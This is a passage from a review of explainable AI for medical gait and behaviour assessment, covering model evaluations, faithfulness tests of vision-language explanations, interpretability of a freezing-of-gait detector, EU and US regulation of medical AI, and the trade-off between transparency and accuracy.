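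Leaving out the skeleton tokens lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, or about ten clips. Chen and colleagues give no interval for this difference, and many of the clips show the same people, so it could be due to chance. Without the tokens, the F1 for Parkinson's fell by only one point and the F1 for myelopathy did not change, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the skeleton helps with such conditions. The F1 fell much more for normal walking, which the full system recognised poorly and the version without skeleton tokens never recognised correctly.

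The F1 of 98.1 for myelopathy may not reflect how well the system recognises gait. TSN scored 100 on this class while getting most of the other clips wrong. All the patients with myelopathy walked along the same hospital corridor, and the people in the public videos did not, so a network could recognise the class from the background. Chen and colleagues describe the cluttered corridor as a rigorous test of whether models rely on such shortcuts, but it could test this only if people with other conditions had walked there too. Without the myelopathy clips, the full system's accuracy would be about 60 per cent.

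### Four experts compare the texts

Chen and colleagues also asked four experts in myelopathy to rate texts from the full system, from the version without skeleton tokens and from the original InternVL. The experts did not know which version had produced which text. Their average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

| Criterion | Full system | Without skeleton tokens | Original InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
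| Cites observable measurements | 4.23 | 1.98 | 2.31 |
| Clear and logical | 3.98 | 2.12 | 2.98 |
| Useful in the clinic | 3.69 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Diagnosis fits the text | 4.15 | 2.13 | 3.85 |

The experts preferred the full system's text in 36 of 52 cases. The 52 cases came from only six patients, and each expert saw a different 13 cases, so the study can't show whether two experts would have agreed about the same text. It also didn't compare text with heatmaps.

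The first criterion is whether a text cites measurements, regardless of whether they are correct. Only the full system received measurements, so it had a built-in advantage. One sample text presents four toe-offs by the right foot and three by the left as evidence of an abnormal gait. Feet alternate, so a healthy person filmed for seven steps would produce the same count. Another sample gives a rate of 173.68 steps per minute, but the paper describes giving the language model only joint angles and doesn't explain where this figure came from.

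All 52 clips showed myelopathy, the class for which the skeleton tokens made no difference to F1. The experts preferred texts full of measurements in cases that the system could diagnose just as well without them. The full system may still have used the measurements, because the researchers trained the two versions separately and they may work differently, but the experts' ratings are not evidence that it did.

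The version without skeleton tokens scored only 2.13 for how well the diagnosis matched the text. This may be because the classifier and the language model work separately and can contradict each other.

For one video that was hard to judge by eye, an expert favoured the explanation with measurements because "the data suggests otherwise". If clinicians defer to such measurements, they could easily rely too much on wrong ones.

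### A Parkinson's system that receives the symptoms as tags

*Explainable Parkinson's Disease Gait Recognition Using Multimodal RGB-D Fusion* (Alnaasan, Sarowar and Kim, 2025) describes a system that combines colour video with depth video, which records how far each point is from the camera. The system processes colour and depth in separate networks, then merges their results to classify the walk as normal or resembling Parkinson's disease. It achieved an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.850 for colour alone. The researchers instructed participants to walk with reduced arm swing, short steps or freezing, so the result doesn't show how well the system would recognise patients. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

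The language model here is TinyLlama. Like the one in BioGait-VLM, it is frozen, meaning that the researchers did not train it further. It receives the classification, its confidence and a numerical summary of the video, and can also receive tags such as "reduced-arm-swing" from the annotated dataset. Adding the tags raised classification accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, and clinicians' ratings of the reports from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5. A refined version reached 82.5 per cent accuracy and a rating of 4.2.

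The tags already contain the findings that the report is supposed to provide. In the published example, the system's report reproduces the reference symptoms exactly, which a language model could do by copying the tags without using the video. In a clinic, someone would first have to identify the symptoms and enter them. BioGait-VLM's language model at least receives measurements that software estimated from the patient's video.

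### What a clinician can check in a sentence

Suppose a report reads "Parkinson's disease is likely because arm swing is reduced". This sentence makes three claims: that the patient's arms swing less than normal, that reduced arm swing is a sign of Parkinson's, and that it raised this patient's score. A neurologist can check the first claim against the video and knows from training that the second is true. Nothing on the screen shows whether the third is true, but it is easy to believe when the first two are true.

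A language model can get the first two claims right without information about how the classifier reached its result. BioGait-VLM's instructions describe parkinsonian gait as having shuffling steps and reduced arm swing. The language model could repeat that description for a patient whose diagnosis depended on something else.

For some gait models, a written explanation could differ greatly from what the model relies on. *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* audits models that use walking data to distinguish neurodegenerative diseases. If such a model relies mainly on clues to a patient's age or sex, an explanation that cites uneven strides would misdescribe how the model reached its result, even if the patient's strides are uneven.

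In *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used joint measurements to list gait deviations in eight children. A gait expert's ratings of its findings ranged from 65.2 per cent of the maximum score for knee rotation to 90.6 per cent for the hip. This is evidence that many of the descriptions were right, but agreement with an expert can't show what led the model to them.

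### Do stated reasons match what drives the answer?

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examines the faithfulness of explanations from vision-language models in general. The researchers made 5,307 pairs of everyday pictures by removing one object with an image editor. They asked eight models the same question about both pictures in each pair and checked whether the explanations mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it changes the answer a lot.

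The size of the change is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all possible answers, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the probabilities of three answers go from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 40, 50 and 10 per cent, the change is (30 + 30 + 0) ÷ 2 = 30 percentage points.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentioned the object. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the correlation averaged 0.30 on one set of questions and 0.26 on the other. When they reasoned first, it averaged 0.20 and 0.13. The explanations were therefore weakly related to what affected the answers. Even very faithful explanations would not reach a correlation of 1, because a mention is yes or no while the change can be any size.

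The study also checked whether editing alone affected the answers. When the editor reproduced a picture without removing anything, one model's probabilities changed by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 9.6 when it removed an object. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the editing, but probably not most of it.

A cruder score penalised a model only if its answer switched and its explanations left out the object. This score averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, mainly because few answers switched. A developer of a gait-assessment model who looked only for changed diagnoses could get a similarly flattering result.

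One of the eight models was larger than the model used in BioGait-VLM and related to it, and its results were about average. Each of the eight produced both the answer and the explanation. In BioGait-VLM, a separate classifier produces the diagnosis, so there is less reason to expect the explanation to match the diagnosis.

### An arm-swing test

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) edits the evidence in a picture that a model's explanation cites, then checks whether the model's new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. The best of the six models tested scored only 0.60 out of 1. Developers could test gait systems in a similar way.

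For gait, a developer could take a patient whose text cites reduced arm swing, and widen the swing of the arms in the skeleton while leaving the legs unchanged:

new shoulder angle = average angle + c × (old angle − average angle)

If the shoulder swings between −5° and 5° around an average of 0°, then c = 3 widens the swing to between −15° and 15°. The developer would run the system again and compare both outputs:

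| | Text stops citing reduced arm swing | Text still cites it |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Arm swing affected the score, and the text reflects the change | Arm swing affected the score, but the text is wrong about the new walk |
| Score stays the same | The text reflects the change, but arm swing may not have affected the score | Neither output responded to arm swing |

An unchanged score is not always a fault because, as Ding and colleagues point out, the remaining evidence may be enough to support the same answer. A patient who also shuffles might still get a high score for Parkinson's, so the developer should also test whether arm swing matters once the steps are normal.

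If only the skeleton were changed in BioGait-VLM, the video would still show stiff arms, so the score might stay the same. A fairer test would use two animated figures that differ only in arm swing. The developer would also need to make equally large changes to joints that the text doesn't mention, and to repeat the test with many patients. Even then, as Ding and colleagues stress, passing would mean only that the test had found no inconsistency.

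Left and right need a separate test, since many gait problems affect one side. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) altered one detail in the written reasoning of two medical vision-language models that answer questions about scans and X-rays. In 73.5 and 61.6 per cent of cases respectively, the models then gave the answer that the altered reasoning implied. When the altered detail was the side of the body, they did so in only 17.2 and 47.4 per cent. Such an edit could not change BioGait-VLM's diagnosis, because its classifier doesn't use the text.

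Neither Chen and colleagues nor Alnaasan and colleagues report a test of whether their texts match what drove the diagnosis.

### Looking inside a detector of freezing

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations directly. *FoGConcept* (Chi, Clapham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network that detects freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which people briefly cannot step although they want to walk. The network uses motion sensors on both ankles, not video. The researchers tested it on each of 23 patients after training it on the others, and its F1 score was 94.2 out of 100.

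For every hundredth of a second, the network represents the movement as 128 numbers, which have no obvious meaning individually. Chi and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as a sum of features:

128 internal numbers ≈ constant + sum over active features of (strength of the feature × direction of the feature)

Each direction is also a list of 128 numbers. The autoencoder has 2,048 features but can use at most 32 at a time, which encourages each feature to represent something specific. Little is lost in the rewriting, since putting the rewritten numbers back into the detector changed the predicted probability of freezing by an average of only 0.13 percentage points.

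To find out which features affected the output, the researchers altered them. Wherever a feature was active, they added a multiple of its direction and let the detector finish its calculation:

altered numbers = original numbers + α × direction of the feature

With two numbers instead of 128, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an α of 0.5 would change (1.0, 0.2) to (1.3, 0.6). The researchers tried a range of positive and negative values of α and kept a feature if the average probability of freezing varied by at least 10 percentage points. They then checked whether the same movement recurred in the recordings where each of these features was most active.

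Of the 2,048 features, 284 were active often enough to count, 38 passed the 10-point threshold, and 9 corresponded to a movement that the researchers could name:

| Effect of strengthening the feature | Movements |
|---|---|
| Raises the probability of freezing | Start of a freeze, trembling in place, shuffling steps |
| Lowers the probability of freezing | Starting to walk, left foot strike, right foot strike, regular walking, pivot turn, end of walking |

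Most of these effects make clinical sense. The effect for pivot turns may seem surprising because people with Parkinson's often freeze while turning, but the feet in the sample recording rotate smoothly one after the other, which suggests a successful turn.

Changing the internal numbers in any direction could affect the output, so the researchers compared each named feature with 1,000 random directions of the same length. Eight of the nine features had a larger effect than every random direction, and the ninth, regular walking, had a larger effect than at least 95 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the detector's output depends on these features. The 10-point threshold is much weaker evidence, because on a second dataset 96 features passed it but only 45 had a larger effect than 95 per cent of the random directions.

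Three experts independently described the movements in sample recordings, and at least two of them agreed on eight of the nine features. The patterns also recurred in 13 patients whose recordings the researchers had not used to name the features, although they had trained the final network and the autoencoder on all 23 patients. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with 22 other patients, they found all nine movements again. With a deeper network, they found only seven of the nine, plus a new one in each dataset, such as one foot freezing while the other keeps trying to step. Developers would therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever they changed the model.

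Chi and colleagues named only nine of the 38 features that passed the threshold. The other 29 showed no consistent movement that they could recognise, and some of these may matter just as much. The researchers also altered the features only inside the network. They have no reliable way to convert the altered numbers back into sensor signals, so they can't show that any real walk would produce them.

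### An explanation for the user and an examination of the mechanism

BioGait-VLM gives a clinician a readable text about one patient, but nobody has shown that the text describes how the system reached the diagnosis. FoGConcept gives researchers evidence about how a detector works, but a neurologist can't learn from it why the detector raised an alarm at a particular moment. A list of active features would hardly help, since most of them have no names. The detector also remains a black box, unlike concept-based models, which are designed from the start to base their decisions on named concepts.

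Researchers could check a written explanation by examining the detector's internal mechanism. If the text attributed an alarm to shuffling, they could see whether the shuffling feature was active in that recording, then weaken it and see whether the predicted probability of freezing fell. If the probability hardly changed, the text would probably be wrong about the detector, even if the patient was shuffling. A similar examination of BioGait-VLM might reveal a feature that responds to the hospital corridor, which its language model would be unlikely to include in an explanation.

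## What European and American law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to help clinicians make sense of an output, and it gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision. But no provision plainly obliges a manufacturer to show why a model gave one patient a particular score. The Trondheim researchers tested heatmaps partly because they understood the Act to require explanations. Developers often overstate European law by claiming that it obliges every medical AI system to explain its outputs. American law exempts some software from regulation if a professional can review the basis of its advice, but software that analyses video generally can't use that exemption.

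### How a medical device comes under the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under one of the safety laws listed in Annex I. One of those laws, the Medical Device Regulation, requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition, but not medical diagnosis as such.

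Most of the clinical systems in the earlier sections would therefore be high-risk through Annex I if a company sold them in the EU. The AI Act's requirements apply in addition to the medical-device rules, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026).

These requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its preamble, the EU did this because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. A manufacturer that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law, and the standards could settle how much transparency is enough. Standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management,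 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once the manufacturer significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, and these may include systems sold to some public hospitals.

The amendment also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. It could limit the provisions on transparency and human oversight, so their final form for medical devices is still uncertain. Machinery has already moved to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission proposed the same move for medical devices in December 2025, in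 a separate revision of the device rules, but the July amendment didn't move medical devices.

### What "interpret" means in Articles 13 and 14

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation or professional using the system, such as a hospital or care home. The article gives patients and parents no direct rights.

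The manufacturer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and the foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and give deployers information that helps them interpret that output. The natural reading is that a company must describe heatmaps if its software draws them, but need not add them if it doesn't.

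The phrase "where applicable" suggests that the lawmakers did not intend to require an explanation of every output. One could still argue that the general duty requires one, because nobody can properly interpret an output without knowing what produced it. That argument is strongest where a clinician cannot use the system safely with only a score.

"Interpret" in Article 13 is closer to NIST's usage than to the working definition of interpretability. Suppose software reports a 76 per cent risk of cerebral palsy for a baby. To interpret that output in the Act's sense, a clinician needs to know whether the figure is a calibrated probability, how often such scores are wrong, and whether the developers tested the system on similar babies. She doesn't need to follow the calculation through 70 networks. The manufacturer could probably provide the information she needs in a manual.

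Recital 72 goes further and calls for systems designed so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works", which is much closer to the working definition. Courts use recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

Article 13 mainly requires documentation, which can reveal things that an explanation of one output can't. For example, the instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which could show problems like SenseToKnow's higher rate of false alarms among Black children.

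Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The manufacturer must provide it in such a way that they can:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

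Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it mentions explanation tools only as an example. It therefore requires an understanding mostly of what the system can do and when it fails. A physiotherapist could meet this standard without knowing how the model combines its inputs.

A heatmap might help a clinician interpret an output but, as the chest X-ray experiment suggests, do little to reduce automation bias. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs. A hospital might try to build this awareness with a training session, but holding one wouldn't show that its clinicians had become any better at rejecting wrong outputs.

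### Article 86 and the patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision about them is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

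That last condition excludes a medical device that is high-risk only through Annex I, so a patient whose treatment changed because of such a device might have no right under Article 86. But a job applicant rejected with the help of interview software like that in the ChaLearn contest could use the article, because recruitment is in Annex III.

Where the right exists, it covers the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the deployer's decision may be quite different from explaining the model's output. For example, a clinic that refuses a patient a place in a rehabilitation programme could explain that software had classified his walk as showing advanced disease, that the physiotherapist's examination had found the same, and that the programme takes only people at an early stage. The patient would know how the clinic had used the software, but not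 which features of his walk had led to the classification.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, wants more from it. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that the information must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. The patient in the example would find it hard to do so without knowing what the software had measured.

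Article 86 may apply to more medical systems than a first reading of Annex III suggests. Annex III includes biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into categories using data about their body or behaviour, if the system infers a sensitive characteristic such as health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that captures patients' gait to detect early symptoms of disease and sorts the patients into early and advanced stages.

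BioGait-VLM does something very similar when it assigns a walk to one of eight classes. The same reasoning could cover an app that infers autism from a toddler's face and head movements, or software that infers cerebral palsy from a baby's kicking. Most of the systems in the earlier sections might then fall under Article 86. But the guidelines are still a consultation draft, so the Commission could narrow or drop the example.

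The amended Article 43, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that fall under both annexes. Their manufacturers follow the assessment procedure for the product, which in this case is the medical device procedure. The provision doesn't specify which starting date applies to these systems. Read literally, the Annex III date applies, so manufacturers would have to comply eight months earlier.

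The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Because the right in Article 86 depends on that classification, it is unclear whether anyone can use it before those rules take effect.

### A pain detector and a depression detector

The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Since February 2025 it has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban on the grounds that the scientific basis is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor. Other uses are legal, but Annex III classifies them as high-risk.

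Recital 18 excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue" from the definition of emotion recognition. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. A system like PainChek, which uses a lowered brow to score pain, is therefore outside the definition. If the manufacturer used the same facial movements to add a label such as "frightened", that function would be emotion recognition.

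Classifying pain as a purely physical state is convenient but scientifically doubtful. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience. The concerns in Recital 44 also apply to pain, since the Thai researchers thought their patients might show less of it in front of others. Still, Recital 18 explicitly lists pain as a physical state, and a court would probably follow it.

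Depression is harder to classify. The Commission seems to treat detecting it as inferring an emotion. A developer could argue that software which diagnoses depression from slow head movements identifies a disorder instead, since the recital's examples of emotions include sadness but not depression. However, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that a system to detect depression or burnout at work would remain prohibited. The medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing. Such a system would need an exception only if it fell within the definition of emotion inference.

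On that reading, the answers for three systems are:

| | Pain detector for care-home residents | Depression detector for clinic patients | Depression detector for monitoring employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition? | No | Probably | Yes, according to the Commission |
| Permitted under the ban? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Not relevant |
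| Articles 13 and 14 apply from | 2 August 2028, as a medical device | 2 December 2027 | Not relevant |
| Right under Article 86? | Not as emotion recognition | Yes, if the decision meets the other conditions | Not relevant |

The duty in the third row comes from Article 50, which also covers biometric categorisation, as the European Commission notes in its transparency guidance. It requires only that people know such a system is in use, and doesn't entitle them to learn how it works or why it gave a result.

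CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists the detection of pain or fatigue among the practices the ban does not cover. An employer could therefore film warehouse workers for signs of pain without breaking the ban, but not for signs of depression. Data-protection and employment law might well stop the filming for pain too.

A clinic's depression detector could be legal even if it counts as emotion recognition, because a patient seeking treatment is not in a workplace or school. The medical exception matters more when care is provided in one of those settings, for instance when a university's health service uses a therapeutic system with a student who has come for help.

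If the Commission keeps its gait example, however, the pain detector could lose most of its advantage. PainChek uses the face, among other things, to sort people into four pain levels. Because a pain level is information about health, PainChek could be a biometric categorisation system. It would then fall under Annex III, with the earlier date, the duty to inform residents and a possible right under Article 86, even though pain is not an emotion.

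### Automated decisions under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people an older and in some ways stronger right, under Article 15, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because her credit was insufficient according to an automated assessment. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to give her what is known as a counterfactual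 explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data-protection authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

This right covers an explanation of one decision, and comes closest to requiring explainability in the working sense. Publishing the fall-risk formula would make the model interpretable but would probably not satisfy the Court. It would be more useful to tell the patient how much steadier his steps needed to be to avoid the flag. The words "actually applied" also suggest that the explanation must be faithful, so BioGait-VLM's untested text would be a risky answer to such a request.

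Most clinical decisions fall outside this right, though. It covers decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a paediatrician examines a toddler, considers the app's score alongside the family's account and then decides on a referral, the decision isn't solely automated. Article 15 could be read as giving a right to information in other cases, but it doesn't clearly do so. The parents can still ask for the personal data held about their child, including the score.

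A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a clinician signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) of December 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, the human involved must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. A doctor who approves every output without looking at the patient would not meet that test.

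Screening could raise the problem in a less obvious way. Suppose a clinic sends toddlers to a specialist only if the app flags them, and a clinician reviews only the flagged children. The software alone then decides that an unflagged child won't be referred. If that child is autistic, the missed referral could delay help for years. The parents would have a good argument that Article 22 applies.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap that clinicians' involvement leaves, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output even when a person makes them. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, this means that the GDPR comes first and Article 86 matters only for what the GDPR leaves out. Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 clearly entitles a patient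 to an explanation when the device falls outside Annex III and the clinician gives real thought to its output. This may be the most common situation in practice.

### The American exemption for decision-support software

In the United States, Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 to remove some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Such software doesn't need FDA authorisation. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

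1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health-care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

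The fourth condition involves both documenting the software and explaining the particular recommendation. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, recommends that manufacturers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and its validation, and explain its logic in plain language. It also recommends showing the professional relevant information about the individual patient, including what is missing. A score of 0.81 with no reasons would be unlikely to meet this condition, though the professional doesn't necessarily have to be able to trace every calculation.

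However, software must meet all four conditions, and video analysis generally fails the first. The FDA counts images as medical if software analyses them for a medical purpose, even if they were taken for another reason. A parent's phone video would count once an app used it to look for signs of autism. Measurements taken repeatedly over time can also form a "pattern", so it is difficult to meet the condition by first converting the video into a moving skeleton.

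The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, mainly to relax its reading of the third condition. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of several options counted as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change helps some developers, but not those who analyse video, because the first condition comes from the statute and the FDA can't remove it through guidance.

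The exemption depends little on interpretability, as the fall-risk formula shows. If a physiotherapist measured the patient's walk and typed in two numbers, software that added them and showed the sum might qualify. If a camera supplied the same numbers, the system would be a device, even though the model would be just as easy to follow. This makes some sense, because the physiotherapist can't review the camera's measurement as easily as the sum.

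Software that can't use the exemption must follow the ordinary route for medical devices, which includes no general duty to explain individual outputs. The FDA can require information for a particular type of device, as it did for pain-assessment software. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. These recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", which allows for devices whose logic the manufacturer can't describe.

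## Whether transparency costs accuracy

Whether transparency reduces accuracy depends largely on which part of the system developers make transparent. Many developers expect an interpretable model to make more mistakes, so they think they have to use one that nobody can follow, and the law leaves most developers free to do so.

### What a restriction can cost

Suppose a developer considers only models that a clinician could follow, such as sums of up to five named features. These are a small part of all the models that software could fit to the same videos, so:

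lowest training error among models people can follow ≥ lowest training error among all models

Restricting a model to a transparent form, such as a sum of five features, can't improve its best possible fit to the training data, but it may well reduce mistakes on new patients. A network with two million parameters could fit 200 training videos perfectly by memorising each patient's clothes, and then do no better than guessing on the next patient, whereas a sum of five features can memorise very little. The simpler model's advantage would disappear with unlimited data from the same kind of patients, but clinical video studies often have only a few hundred people.

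Transparency could cost accuracy at three points:

- Named features instead of pixels: the software discards everything in the video that the features don't describe.
- A simple model instead of a complex one: both use the same features, but the simple model may miss ways in which they combine.
- An explanation of a finished model: a separate method produces a heatmap, a chart or a text.

Adding an explanation does not necessarily change a model's accuracy. Software that calculates Shapley values, for example, does not change the model's parameters, so every patient gets the same score as before. Accuracy can change if the developers simplify the model to make it easier to explain, or train it to produce explanations. A clinician may also decide differently after seeing an explanation, but that affects the clinician's accuracy, not the model's.

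When a simple formula on a few features is less accurate than a network on pixels, the features may account for some of the gap, though people often attribute all of it to the formula. In the ChaLearn contest, for example, TUD's features probably lowered its accuracy more than its linear model did. SenseToKnow's two-feature model differed from the full one only in its features, so any gap in accuracy between those two came from the features.

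### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, she says, simple models such as logistic regression usually do about as well as neural networks or boosted trees. In Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models performed just as well.

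She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, which revealed problems in the data and false assumptions that they could correct. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset does not measure this benefit.

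Why should an accurate simple model exist in the first place? Rudin bases her answer on the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + ε

The developer chooses the tolerance ε. If the best model is wrong for 15 per cent of patients and ε is 2 percentage points, the set contains every model that is wrong for 17 per cent or fewer. With 200 patients, the standard error of a 15 per cent error rate is about 2.5 points, so the data may not reliably distinguish these models. Rudin thinks that a large and varied set probably includes a model that people can follow.

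*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this under certain assumptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates the main assumption, that every complex model lies within some distance δ of a simple one. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls of models, each with radius δ, then it contains at least four simple models, one in each ball.

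That assumption is plausible for a table of ten measurements, but not for raw pixels. A short formula based on the brightness of individual pixels would be very unlikely to agree with a good network after the patient took a step to the left, because different pixels would then show the patient.

According to a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the set of equally good models is large if several very different kinds of model perform about equally well. A drawback of a large set, as *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes, is that equally good models may give different predictions for the same person. A toddler's parents could then receive a different result, with a different but equally faithful reason, depending on which model the developer picked.

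### Most of the evidence comes from tables

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Methods that kept their models as small as possible took much longer to train. Interpretable models can also be less accurate, even on tabular data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 tasks from drug research. Opaque combinations of models were more accurate than single decision trees and rule lists, though the loss in accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited.

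Video is different because somebody first has to decide what to measure. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. Her counterexample is a prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. It might identify a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble a stored head and a stored throat. The model actually calculates its answer from a weighted sum of these similarities, and such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from.

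Behaviour is harder to match in this way than a sparrow's head, because a single picture can't show a hesitation between two steps. Even if a network matched whole clips, a clinician couldn't tell whether it had matched the movement or something in the background, such as the carpet.

Evidence from tabular data is still relevant to part of a video system. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026) uses software to describe children's involuntary movements by their size, variability and rhythm. The paper describes the learning problem as "tabular rather than purely visual" once the software has computed these descriptors. Rudin's argument then applies to the choice of model, but it can't be used to determine how much useful information the descriptors left out.

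### What the pneumonia model revealed

Accuracy on past patients can also depend on a pattern that would be dangerous in use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known example in 2015, from a pneumonia project he had worked on in the 1990s. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the team decided not to use it on patients because a rule-based model trained on the same data had a visible rule that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed.

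Removing the pattern would probably have made the model slightly less accurate on test patients from the same hospitals, because the pattern was true of past patients, who had received more aggressive treatment. It would then have looked as though transparency had reduced accuracy.

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) points out that understanding the mathematics was not enough to explain why asthma appeared to protect people from dying of pneumonia. Someone also had to know how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma. Most doctors would find the apparent protection odd, but a wrong rule about SenseToKnow's "eyebrow complexity" might not surprise anyone.

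### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues named this design in 2020. The first step can be a deep network that uses every pixel, while the second can be as simple as a weighted sum.

In an invented example, a network watches a patient walk and rates three concepts from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present). The second step is:

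Parkinson's score = 3 × reduced arm swing + 4 × shuffling + 1 × stooping

The software flags the patient if the score reaches 4.

| | Reduced arm swing | Shuffling | Stooping | Score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's ratings | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Clinician corrects the arm swing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | No |
| Same walk, filmed in a gymnasium | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 | No |

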